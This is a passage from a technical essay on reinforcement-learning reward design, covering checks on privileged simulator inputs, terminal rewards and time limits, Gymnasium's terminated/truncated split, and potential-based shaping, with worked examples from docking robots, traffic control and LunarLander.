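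Hu and colleagues used the treadmill's speed instead. A controller adjusted the belt to keep pace with the robot, based on the robot's tilt and the force on a robot arm that supported it with elastic ropes. After 20 minutes of training on hardware, the robot walked about twice as fast as it had with the policy from simulation. They had no sensor for ground reaction forces, which a simulator also supplies, but they suggest putting a force plate under the treadmill.

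A substitute reward can have new flaws. A robot that leaned or pulled on its ropes might change the belt speed without walking any better. A check on where the number comes from can't detect this, because treadmill speed is a real measurement. The same check would also have accepted the useless torso velocity from motion tracking.

### Rewards for differences the policy cannot detect

A reward can also cause trouble within simulation if it depends on something the policy can neither observe nor infer. Suppose that the docking robot sometimes drives on a wet floor and its policy receives only the current distance and direction of the dock. At full speed, the wheels move at 1 metre per second, but on the wet floor the robot covers only half that distance and slips at 0.5 metres per second. At half speed, it doesn't slip. Counting only progress and slip, the rewards per step are:

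| | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0.20 | 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15 |
| Half speed | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The robot should slow down only on the wet floor, but it can't tell which floor it is on. If 20% of steps are on wet floor, the robot earns an average reward of 0.13 at full speed and 0.10 at half speed, so it learns to drive at full speed everywhere, despite the slip penalty. A robot that could detect the wet floor would earn 0.18. If more than about 29% of steps were on wet floor, the robot that can't detect it would instead learn to drive at half speed everywhere.

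More generally, a policy without memory has to treat all states with the same observation $o$ alike. The reward that guides it is an average over those states,

$$\bar r(o, a) = \sum_s P(s \mid o)\, r(s, a).$$

A critic with access to the slip could predict the penalty more accurately, but the policy would still have to choose one speed for both floors.

Memory can solve the problem. If the policy also receives the previous distance and its last command, it can detect that full throttle brought it 5 centimetres closer instead of 10. UniLab gives its policy at least 15 consecutive observations. They don't include the torso height that the reward uses, but the policy can probably infer it from the joint angles and the body's tilt while the hind feet are on the ground.

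### Labels that follow a quantity through a formula

To check where a reward gets its inputs, a language needs a list of readable quantities and their sources. The notation for the cube-lifting reward already had a `from` clause. The designer can add a statement of where each source exists and where the reward has to work:

```
source lidar      on simulation, robot
source simulator  on simulation

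input d    : length [0 m, 10 m]     from lidar
input slip : speed  [0 m/s, 2 m/s]  from simulator

reward docking on simulation, robot
```

Each input then has a label listing the places where it is available. An expression is available only where all its inputs are, so the checker takes the intersection of their labels. A constant is available everywhere. The distance `d` has the label {simulation, robot} and the slip has {simulation}, so any sum that includes both has {simulation}. The designer has asked for a reward that works in both places, and the checker can report that the slip term prevents this.

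The rule also has to cover conditions. In the code below, the only number added to the reward is a constant, but whether the program adds it depends on the slip:

```python
if sim.wheel_slip > 0.5:
    r += -1.0
```

The result must therefore also take the condition's label, and a variable that stores a value between steps must keep that value's label. With these rules, the checker needs only one pass through the text of a program without loops. It should ignore terms with a fixed weight of zero, because designers use zero weights to switch terms off, and UniLab's code skips such terms.

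Some quantities don't fit either label. A robot can in principle estimate the motion of its centre of mass from its motion sensors, but *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* explains that the estimate drifts quickly during a fall, when it is most important for a recovery policy. Labelling this quantity as available on the robot would therefore be correct for normal walking but not for falling. The language could add a label for estimates and require a stated accuracy, but someone would have to test that accuracy on the robot.

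### A type system that limits operations

Programming-language researchers have already designed a related check. Dal Lago, Gavazzo and Ghyselen (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning, Effect Handlers, and the State Monad*, divide a reinforcement learning program into an environment, a learner and user code that connects the two. The parts communicate through four operations. In their example, the program repeatedly plays one of six slot machines:

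- `choice` asks the learner which machine to play;
- `do` plays it;
- `observe` returns the winnings;
- `reward` reports a number back to the learner.

An effect handler is the code that carries out an operation when a program calls it. In a type-and-effect system, the type of each program includes a list of the operations it may call. The statement

$$\vdash_E C : T$$

means that program $C$ produces a result of type $T$ and that $E$ contains every operation it may leave for other code to handle. The learner's list contains operations for getting a simplified observation and the available actions, but not `observe` itself. If a programmer writes a learner that calls `observe`, the checker rejects it before the program runs.

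Dal Lago and colleagues prove that a program that passes the check can't get stuck on an operation missing from its list, if the basic functions always return a result. They wanted to make one learner reusable in many environments, but the same method can control access to sensors. A reward language could provide `read_lidar`, `read_encoders` and `read_simulator` as separate operations and leave `read_simulator` off the list for any reward that must run on a robot.

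A check on which operations a reward calls would be easy to evade on its own. The docking reward would fail because it reads `sim.wheel_slip` itself, but it would pass if the designer moved that line into the calling code and gave the reward the slip as an ordinary number. Labels on values prevent this because the number keeps its label when it enters the function. A reward language therefore needs labels on values, and operation lists are useful mainly for code that the label rule can't follow in detail.

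### Verdicts on the slip term

| Use of the reward | Result of the check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Training in simulation only | The checker accepts the term. | There is no flaw to prevent. |
| Further training or monitoring on the robot | The label {simulation} doesn't include the robot. | Rejected |
| Training in simulation, with a policy that can't detect slip | The checker can only warn that slip is not among the policy's inputs. | Caught if declared |

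"Rejected" assumes that the language requires a source for every input and a place of use for every reward.

To repair the term for hardware, the designer could take the wheel speed from the encoders and subtract the robot's speed toward the dock, calculated from successive distance readings. This works only while the robot drives straight at the dock, and it adds noise. If each distance reading can be off by 1 centimetre, the speed over a 0.1-second step can be off by 0.2 metres per second. The penalty can then be wrong by 0.1, as much as the whole time penalty for that step. The checker would accept the repaired term, but the designer might reasonably decide to drop it.

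The label can't show whether a policy that doesn't observe slip directly can infer it, because that depends on the policy's memory and on the physics. The designer can declare that the policy must respond to slip, and the checker can then refuse a setup that gives the policy no relevant input. A rule against every reward that uses something outside the policy's inputs would be simpler, but it would also reject many rewards that work.

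### The cost of sensor limits in traffic-signal control

*Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues, 2020) shows how much performance a designer of traffic-light rewards might lose by using only what sensors can measure. It tests 12 rewards in a simulation of a real junction in Greater Manchester. The simulation was calibrated with 3.5 months of sensor data, and the agent received only data that the junction's cameras could provide. The study leaves out one popular reward because it needs data from beyond the junction.

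The rewards need different equipment. Wire loops under the road are enough to measure queues, but a reward based on waiting time needs a system that recognises individual vehicles. The researchers trained ten agents with each reward, kept the best, and measured how long vehicles waited on average:

| Reward | What it measures | Low demand | Near capacity | Above capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared queues | queue lengths | 6.4 s | 8.6 s | 16.2 s |
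| Stopped time | waiting time of each vehicle | 6.6 s | 11.9 s | 26.3 s |
| Average speed, adjusted for demand | vehicle speeds | 6.1 s | 8.2 s | 14.3 s |
| None (a standard UK controller) | presence of vehicles | 8.7 s | 14.8 s | 27.9 s |

Although the goal was to reduce waiting time, the reward that measured it directly did much worse in heavy traffic than one that needs only queue lengths. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest that stopped time depends too much on earlier steps and leaves out cars creeping forward. Restricting the designer to queue lengths would have added less than half a second of waiting compared with the best reward at the two lower levels of demand, and about two seconds at the highest. These figures come from one simulated junction and the best of ten runs, so they don't show that sensor limits usually add so little waiting time.

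The study also gives a reason to allow some rewards that use information the policy lacks. The agent received only each lane's occupancy and the state of the lights over the previous 12 seconds. It never received vehicle speeds, but the speed-based reward produced the shortest waits. The agent could probably infer enough about how traffic was moving from 12 seconds of occupancy data.

Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton (2020) added pedestrians in a follow-up with 30 rewards, *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control*. They defined delay for cars by how far each vehicle's speed fell below the maximum. The pedestrian sensors detect only whether someone is there, so they used time in the queue for pedestrians. They chose this measurable quantity before training, as a source declaration would encourage a designer to do.

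One of the paper's formulas also has an apparent sign error that a source check would miss. As printed, the reward for average speed adds pedestrians' waiting time, so the agent scores higher when they wait longer. This is probably a misprint, because the paper reports that speed-based rewards gave the shortest waits for both pedestrians and vehicles. A declaration that the reward must fall as waiting time rises would have exposed the error.

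### Privileged state in labelling functions

Languages based on named events, such as reward machines, seem to rule out privileged reads, because their specifications can't mention a simulator at all. But the labelling function behind those events is usually ordinary code. UniLab's task for the four-legged robot contains a function that could serve as one. In simplified form, it is

```
standing = torso_height >= 0.424 and upright_score >= 0.5
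```

where the height limit is 80% of the 0.53-metre target. A formal specification could reward `standing` without any reference to height, yet the event depends on the exact height from the simulator.

The slip term can read privileged state in the same way. The designer defines the event `skidding` as `sim.wheel_slip > 0.2` and writes the rule "always not skidding". A checker that examines only the rule won't detect the privileged read. Dal Lago and colleagues' system has a similar gap, because the code between the environment and the learner may call `observe` and control what is passed on. Their types prevent the learner from calling `observe`, but they don't limit what that code puts into the simplified observation.

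The remedy is to apply the label rule to the labelling function too, so that `skidding` inherits the label {simulation} and the checker rejects any rule for the robot that uses it. The designer then has to write the labelling function in the restricted language, or at least list the operations it may call. A neural network that recognises skidding from camera images would pass, since its input exists on the robot, but the label wouldn't show how often the network was wrong. If an engineer replaces the simulator's test with such a network, the formal rule stays the same, but the behaviour it rewards may change.

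## Episode endings: terminal rewards and time limits

The docking reward has no line about how an episode ends, but the ending affects the value of every other line. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes termination as entering an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and which gives a reward of 0 at every step. Whether that 0 is a gain or a loss depends on the reward the agent would have received by continuing.

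Adding the same constant to every step's reward can therefore change the task. If the docking robot received a reward of 0.1 per step instead of −0.1, the return for idling through a full episode would be 8.66 instead of −8.66, while the return for crashing on the first step would rise by only 0.2. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives the general rule that a constant shift keeps the best policies the same if all possible trajectories from each state have the same length. Tasks with a goal or a way to fail usually don't meet this condition.

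### Step costs that make failure attractive

Suppose that every step pays at least $l$, a negative number that interval analysis can supply, and that at most $T$ steps remain. An agent that keeps going without failing then collects at least

$$l + \gamma l + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} l = l\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

Let $F$ be the whole reward on a step that ends in failure, including that step's ordinary charges. Failing now is never better than continuing if

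$$F \le l\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side is lowest when the most steps remain, so one check at the start of the episode covers all later steps.

For the docking robot, counting only the time charge, $l$ is −0.1 and the threshold is −8.66. A collision gives −5 plus the time charge, or −5.1, which is above the threshold, so the reward fails the check. If at least 71 steps remain, a robot that hasn't yet learned to find the dock gets a higher return by hitting the nearest wall than by idling. Even successful docking is worse than an immediate crash if the drive takes more than 140 steps, because its discounted return is then below −5.1, despite the bonus of 10 at the end.

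*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) reports the same effect in an agent trained to play the survival game Crafter, which offers a finite amount of reward. Once the agent had collected most of it, the agent often walked into lava. Lava ends the episode without a penalty, whereas hunger and combat gradually reduce the agent's health, with a small penalty for each loss. Because $F$ is 0 and continuing is worth slightly less than 0, the rewards alone explain the behaviour, though the paper compares the agent's condition to depression.

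One of the driving rewards in Knox's slides has a similar problem. The episode ends with a reward of −50 for a collision or for running out of time, −10 for running a red light, and −1 for being in the wrong lane. The agent also gets −1 for each step the car is stationary. Counting only these terms, an agent that would otherwise wait two more steps gets a higher total reward by ending the episode in the wrong lane. Another term rewards distance from other vehicles, which could offset this. Since a timeout and a collision have the same penalty, an agent about to run out of time loses almost nothing by crashing.

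### Step rewards that make finishing unattractive

A corresponding condition applies to success rewards. If the reward per step is at most $u$, with $u > 0$, an agent that never finishes collects at most $u(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$. A success reward $S$ above that amount makes finishing now better than never finishing.

However, the agent can also postpone success and collect the bonus later. Waiting $n$ steps first pays at most

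$$u\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^n S,$$

and this is no more than $S$ exactly when $S \ge u/(1-\gamma)$. The safe condition for a success bonus therefore doesn't depend on the time limit. Without discounting, no finite bonus is enough, because the agent loses nothing by finishing on the last possible step.

In the docking reward, the effort term has the wrong sign and adds up to 0.2 per step, while the time penalty subtracts 0.1. Counting only these terms and the docking bonus, $u$ is 0.1, so docking must give a reward of at least 10. Docking with the motors off gives 9.9, so the checker rejects the reward. With the sign corrected, no step before docking gives more than −0.1, and the check passes. A check on endings can therefore catch a sign error that a unit check misses.

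*Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a published reward to try this on. A car-like robot that must back out of a dead end earns 500 for escaping, −100 for a collision and −500 for a crash. At each step it also earns

$$|v| + |\omega| + v\cos\theta,$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\omega$ its turning rate and $\theta$ its angle to the exit. According to the paper, the penalties far exceed any gain from these motion terms. If the speed and turning rate can each reach 1, the motion terms pay up to 3 per step. The escape bonus must then be at least 300 at a discount factor of 0.99, which it is, but 600 at 0.995, which it isn't. The failure check passes at any discount factor, since $v\cos\theta$ can never cancel more than $|v|$ and the motion terms never fall below zero.

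Positive step rewards do no harm when the only way to end the episode early is to fail. In the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, a simulated body earns 5 for every step on which its torso is between 1 and 2 metres high, and the episode ends when it leaves that range. Staying upright indefinitely earns a total of 500 at a discount factor of 0.99, so falling forfeits a large future reward even without a penalty. Until version 5, a bug also gave the 5 on steps when the body had fallen. By default the episode ended at the fall, so the bug added only one extra reward, but if a user had turned off the early ending, the body would have kept earning 5 per step while lying on the floor.

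### Imitation learning and the absorbing state

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found such a survival bonus in adversarial imitation learning, which has no handwritten reward. A network called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's. Its output $D$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for actions that look like the expert's. The reward is commonly either $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, or $\log D$, which is never positive. With both, the reward after the episode ends is usually 0.

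Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Another policy goes back to the first state once before finishing. With the positive formula, the discriminator's ideal outputs give rewards of about 0.30 for the step from the first state to the second, 0.48 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route returns 0.77 and the detour returns 1.06, so the agent scores higher by imitating the expert less closely.

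The researchers then tested the formula without training the discriminator, fixing $D$ at 0.5 everywhere so that the agent earned the same positive reward for every action. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that must hop forward without falling, the agent still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score. Good results with this formula on such tasks are therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything. On two tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the same formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

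Kostrikov and colleagues solved the problem by learning a reward for the absorbing state too, instead of fixing it at 0. A static check could not confirm that this works, because the learned value isn't known before training. It could confirm the simpler repair in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026), which bounds the learned reward and subtracts the maximum, so that every step has a negative reward and finishing always stops further losses. This suits manipulation tasks that end only in success. If the robot can also end the episode by failing, the negative rewards bring back the first problem.

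### Why the check is conservative

Both conditions need a bounded reward. With the original clearance term, which has no lower limit, no finite collision penalty passes.

Even with bounds, the check assumes that every step is the worst possible one. With the effort sign corrected and the clearance term repaired, the docking robot can lose up to 2.61 per step without crashing. The threshold is then −226, more than 20 times the size of the docking bonus. To lose that much, the robot would have to face away from the dock, touch an obstacle, skid and drive at full power for 20 seconds. The designer could instead declare that the robot can always stop and wait. A stationary robot incurs no slip or effort penalty, and with the clearance penalty capped at 0.1, it loses at most 0.51 per step, which brings the threshold to about −45.

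Larger penalties can slow learning. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to reach a goal in a small grid with a lava square, with rewards of −0.1 per step and +1 for the goal. A random action replaced a quarter of the agent's choices. They tested lava penalties from 0 to 5 and found that the agent entered the lava more often when the penalty was small and learned more slowly when it was large.

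Their paper also derives a threshold for tasks without discounting. If rewards range from $R_{\min}$ to $R_{\max}$, the reward for failure should be below

$$(R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

(or below $R_{\min}$, if that is lower). Here $D$ is the longest expected time to reach any ending, and $C$ measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. When actions have deterministic outcomes, $C$ is 1. In the paper's simplest example, the goal is two steps away, failure is one step away and each step costs 1. The paper's formula and the inequality above both give −2.

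For the docking robot's time and docking terms, with 200 steps and deterministic outcomes, their formula gives −2,000 instead of −8.66 because it has to cover any task reward within the range, including rewards that are high on the way to a failure. According to the theorem, any smaller penalty also makes the best policy unsafe, which is too strong as written. If the goal in the simple example had a reward of 10, a penalty of 5 would already make the agent avoid the failure, but the formula would require 22.

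The simple inequality also leaves out failures that become unavoidable before they happen. A robot at full speed may be unable to avoid a crash several steps ahead, and it can earn rewards in the meantime. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) allows for this delay. It treats a failed robot as stuck in the failed state and penalizes it by $C$ at every step from then on. $C$ must then exceed the penalty for the worst ordinary step, plus a margin for the delay. If the docking robot's crash becomes unavoidable three steps ahead and the robot can earn 0.1 on each of those steps, the necessary penalty rises from 0.1 to about 0.106 per step. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves more generally that a finite penalty is enough under its assumptions, and that the size needed depends on the maximum time to failure, the reward and the discount factor.

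A reward can pass the check without making the agent careful, because the check compares certain failure with certain survival and doesn't measure how much risk the reward makes acceptable. The intersection reward that Knox and colleagues analysed passes easily, although an agent trained on it breaks even at about one crash in six crossings.

### Time limits inside and outside the task

The value of $T$ depends on whether the time limit is part of the task or only a convenience for training. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish these cases in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. When the limit is part of the task, as in a timed game, the agent needs to observe how much time is left. When the task would continue without the limit, the learning algorithm should bootstrap at the cutoff, meaning that it adds its own estimate of the value of the state where the episode stopped.

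Their grid world shows how much this matters. One corner pays 50, the opposite corner pays 20, each move costs 1, and the episode stops after three steps. They trained three versions of Q-learning:

- An agent that observed the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could reach it, and otherwise stayed put.
- An agent that bootstrapped at the limit learned to head for the 50 from anywhere, which is right if there is no real limit.
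- The standard agent treated the limit as a terminal state but couldn't observe the time. It always went for the nearest goal, even when it had too few steps left, which is wrong for both tasks.

The docking robot's value estimates differ in the same way. Suppose that it idles in one place for the whole episode:

| How training treats the 200-step limit | Estimated value of idling at the start |
|---|---|
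| Part of the task, with the remaining time observed | −8.66 |
| Outside the task, with bootstrapping | −10 |
| Terminal, with the remaining time hidden | about −6.7 |

The last figure arises because the robot's observation is the same at every step and one update in 200 treats it as final, so the estimate $V$ settles where $V = -0.1 + 0.99 \cdot \tfrac{199}{200} V$. When the time limit is not part of the task, the checker has to replace $(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$ with $1/(1-\gamma)$, which changes the threshold for a collision from −8.66 to −10. A collision reward of −9 would pass if the limit is part of the task but fail if it is not.

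Pardo and colleagues also tested PPO on 19 simulated control tasks with ten random seeds each. Adding the remaining time to the agent's inputs significantly improved its performance and stability, especially without discounting, where standard PPO often failed badly. With this input, the Hopper agent learned to dive forward just before the end to gain distance, which would be a fall in a task without a real time limit. When the researchers instead bootstrapped at the cutoff, the agent learned from short episodes to keep hopping for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. The paper gives the length of those training episodes as 200 steps in one place and 300 in another.

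More recent work on human intervention isolates the effect of ending an episode. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert can press a stop button while a robot is acting, and training then adjusts the robot's policy. Treating each stop as a terminal state made the robot avoid interventions even when the added reward was always zero, and its success rate collapsed. The researchers fixed this by marking the stop as a cutoff, so that the algorithm still used the value of the next state.

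### Splitting "done" into "terminated" and "truncated"

Gym originally reported the end of an episode with a single true-or-false value called `done`. A separate dictionary recorded whether a time limit was the cause, but many programmers didn't know about it. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports a small test from July 2022: of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial", only one handled the difference correctly. Gym 0.26 and all versions of Gymnasium therefore return two values, `terminated` for endings that belong to the task and `truncated` for cutoffs from outside it. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the correct learning target as

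```python
vf_target = rew + gamma * (1 - terminated) * vf_next_state
```

The common error was to write `done` in place of `terminated`.

This is a restriction on an interface, and its designers made it inconvenient on purpose. They considered a special version of `done` that carried the extra information but rejected it because old code would have kept running and ignored the difference. With the new interface, code that expects four values from each step receives five, and Python stops with an error. The programmer has to look at the line but may still not understand the distinction. Writing `done = terminated or truncated` restores the old behaviour, and the combined value is correct for deciding when to reset the environment but wrong in the learning target.

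The interface leaves other things unchecked:

- An environment's author can report a time limit as `terminated`, and the library can't tell whether the limit belongs to the task.
- If the limit does belong to the task, nothing forces the author to include the remaining time in the observation.
- Both values can be true at once. Farama Foundation's *v21 to v26 Migration Guide* explains that `truncated` is true at the time limit whether or not the agent has also reached a terminal state, so code that checks `truncated` first may bootstrap when it shouldn't.
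- Success and failure look the same. In Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.utils.step_api_compatibility*, each value is an ordinary boolean, so docking and crashing would both appear as `terminated = True`.

Current work seems to treat the distinction as standard. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that bootstrapping only at time limits is standard practice for its type of algorithm. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast training routines, distinguishes between terminal states, cutoffs and batches of data that end mid-episode. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still calls the distinction the most consequential implementation detail in the field, but gives no measurement to support the ranking.

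*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead runs episodes past the nominal limit until the missing rewards are negligible. For the docking robot's time penalty, reducing the error to 0.1 would take 459 extra steps, more than tripling the length of an episode.

New methods can also introduce new versions of the error. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) examines agents that sample states from later in the same run to learn how likely they are to reach a goal. If a run ends in failure, the method samples only the states before the failure and treats them as the whole future. With weights that shrink by 1% per step, a run that fails after 10 steps counts about ten times too much. A reward language couldn't detect this, because the error is in the learning algorithm.

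### Declaring success, failure and timeout separately

A restricted language could require the designer to state each kind of ending and what it pays. In an invented notation:

```
step                                 pays -0.1
success docked   when d < 0.05 m     pays 10
failure crashed  when contact        pays -5
timeout          after 200 steps     cutoff
```

A specification would use `deadline` instead of `cutoff` for a time limit that is part of the task. A compiler can generate Gymnasium's two values from these lines, and the checker can apply the right inequality to each ending.

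| Flaw | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The reward doesn't show whether docking ends the episode | The docking bonus has to belong to a declared ending | Unwritable |
| A collision costs less than idling | −5.1 is above the threshold of −10 | Rejected |
| Step rewards make it worthwhile to postpone success | The bonus is below $u/(1-\gamma)$ | Rejected |
| A deadline applies but the policy can't observe the time | The remaining time is missing from the declared policy inputs | Rejected |
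| The designer writes `cutoff` for a real deadline | Both are valid | Undetected |
| The training code ignores the difference | The specification is correct | Undetected |

The fourth verdict depends on the language also requiring a list of the policy's inputs. The last verdict would change only if the restriction also covered the training code.

The corrected reward has to pass too, which is harder for the docking robot than the table suggests. With all the reward's terms included and the time limit declared as a cutoff, the collision penalty has to be about 261, or about 51 if the designer declares that the robot can always stop and wait. The success check is stricter still. The progress term can add 0.2 on a single step, and the checker doesn't account for the fact that the robot can't keep approaching the dock forever, so it rejects the bonus of 10 even after the designer corrects the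 effort sign. A larger bonus would pass, but the progress term is shaping and was never meant to compete with docking. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that even shaping built to preserve the best policy needs appropriate treatment of absorbing states.

A checker cannot choose between `cutoff` and `deadline` for the designer, because each can produce behavior that is reasonable to want. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a real ending, a car may cross the line at a speed that would make it crash a moment later. If the finish is only a cutoff, the car learns to drive as though the race continued, and finishes more slowly but under control.

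## Shaping rewards that change the best policy

The progress term in the docking reward gives the robot 2 points for every metre it moves closer to the dock but subtracts nothing when it moves away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who ran into trouble with the same omission in 1998. They trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for riding towards the goal but not punishing it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, around its starting point.

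A year later, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of shaping never changes which policies are best. A restricted language can enforce that form or test for it if the designer separates the shaping from the true reward.

### The shaping theorem

The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which should be higher for states closer to success. The shaping reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

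$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\bigr) + \gamma\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\bigr) + \gamma^2\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\bigr) = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potentials in the middle cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Over $N$ steps, the sum is $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't change $\Phi(s_0)$ because it doesn't choose its starting state. The term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero as $N$ grows if the task never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded. Every policy then earns the same total from shaping, so shaping can't change how the policies rank.

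The proof in Klassen's slides also shows that shaping lowers every policy's expected return from state $s$ by exactly $\Phi(s)$. So if a policy's shaped return is 0.5 below the best possible, its true return is also 0.5 below the best possible. This is useful because training rarely finds the best policy exactly.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that no other shaping term can give this guarantee to a designer who knows nothing about how the environment behaves. To see why, suppose two routes have the same start, end and number of steps, but the shaping term adds 0.2 more reward to the second. If the true reward is 0.1 higher for the first route, the agent would choose the wrong one.

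Designers usually know something about the environment, for instance that a robot can't jump across a room. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves that the converse still holds when the designer knows which transitions are impossible. The proof assumes that wherever a state has two possible successors, the agent might be able to choose between them. A designer who knows the exact transition probabilities has more freedom to change the reward without changing the best policies, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the transformations that do this.

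### What the progress term pays for

The robot moves at most 0.1 metres per step, so driving 0.5 metres toward the dock takes five steps and earns 1.0. Driving back takes another five steps and earns 0 because the code clips negative progress to zero. The robot can therefore earn 1.0 every ten steps by driving back and forth. It can reverse while still facing the dock, so the heading penalty doesn't prevent this.

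In the docking reward, the time penalty happens to conceal the flaw, since ten steps also cost 1.0. Consider a robot that starts 5 metres from the dock, counting only the progress, time and docking terms, without discounting:

| | Dock at once (50 steps) | Drive back and forth ten times, then dock (150 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Docking bonus | 10 | 10 |
| Time penalty | −5 | −15 |
| Progress payments | 10 | 20 |
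| Total | 15 | 15 |

Without the progress rewards, docking at once would score 10 points more. The shaping removes this difference, so the time penalty no longer gives the robot a reason to hurry. A faster robot would do better by delaying. At twice the speed, the same ten steps would earn 2 points and lose 1, and driving back and forth for a full episode would earn 20, twice the docking bonus.

A designer might reasonably want to avoid punishing a robot that has to drive around an obstacle, but this doesn't require clipping the term. Without clipping, the robot loses 1.0 by driving 0.5 metres away and regains 1.0 by coming back, so neither a detour nor driving back and forth changes the term's total.

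The unclipped term, $2(d - d')$, is a difference of potentials with $\Phi = -2d$, but it lacks the discount factor. The safe version at $\gamma = 0.99$ is

$$\gamma\,(-2d') - (-2d) = 2d - 1.98\,d'.$$

Under this formula, a robot that stands still 5 metres from the dock earns $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$ per step, which looks like a reward for doing nothing. If it stands there forever, its discounted shaping rewards add up to $0.1/(1 - 0.99) = 10$. A robot that drives straight to the dock also earns 10 from shaping, but sooner. A reviewer who looked only at the reward for one step would probably reject the safe version and approve the unclipped one.

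### Potentials at the end of an episode

When an episode ends, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ remains in the sum, and the agent's actions affect which state comes last. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Entering them from a state with zero potential gives shaped rewards of $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, respectively, so the agent prefers the zero-reward goal at any discount factor above $10/99$, or about 0.1.

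The same thing can happen to the docking robot if the designer prefers positive numbers and writes $\Phi = 20 - 2d$, even if the collision penalty has been raised to 11 so that crashing is worse than idling without shaping. A robot that hits a wall on its first step, 5 metres from the dock, keeps $0.99 \times 10 = 9.9$ from the shaping. Apart from the constant $-\Phi(s_0)$, crashing now returns about −1.2, while idling forever returns −10.

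Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in any state that ends the episode. The shaping reward on the final step is then $-\Phi(s)$, which cancels everything the shaping added on earlier steps. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final step, but this doesn't work, because the total shaping reward then depends on the potential of the state just before the end.

Grześ treats the state at which a time limit stops the episode as terminal, so its potential must also be zero. This is right if the algorithm assigns no value to that state. If the algorithm instead bootstraps at the cutoff, the potential should keep its usual value, because shaping lowers the correct estimate for the last state by $\Phi(s_N)$, which cancels the leftover term. A compiler can apply the right rule if the designer declares the time limit as a `cutoff` or a `deadline`.

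### LunarLander

LunarLander is a standard exercise from Gym in which a small spacecraft must land on a pad. Its source file, Klimov's *lunar_lander.py*, calculates the main part of the reward as follows, with simplified variable names:

```python
shaping = (-100 * distance - 100 * speed
           - 100 * abs(angle)
           + 10 * left_leg_down + 10 * right_leg_down)
reward = shaping - prev_shaping
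```

The code then subtracts 0.3 for each step the main engine runs at full power and 0.03 for each step a side engine does.

Part of this is careful design. If the craft earned 10 points each time a leg touched the ground, it could collect points by bouncing. Because the shaping reward is a difference of potentials, the craft loses the 10 points when the leg lifts off again, which is intentional according to a comment in the code.

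The formula lacks the discount factor, however. It is equal to safe shaping plus a residue:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\bigr) + (1 - \gamma)\,\Phi(s').$$

The potential is −100 when the craft hovers upright half a screen from the pad. At $\gamma = 0.99$, safe shaping would give a reward of 1 per step for hovering there, while the code gives 0. The residue is therefore a penalty of 1 per step, more than three times the penalty for running the main engine. It probably does little harm, because it mostly pushes the craft to approach the pad, slow down and straighten up sooner. In other tasks, such a residue could make an agent choose a route that gets close to the goal early over a faster route that first leads away from it.

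The discount factor is missing partly because it is part of the learning algorithm, where the environment's code can't access it. For an agent that doesn't discount, the residue is zero and the formula is correct without the factor.

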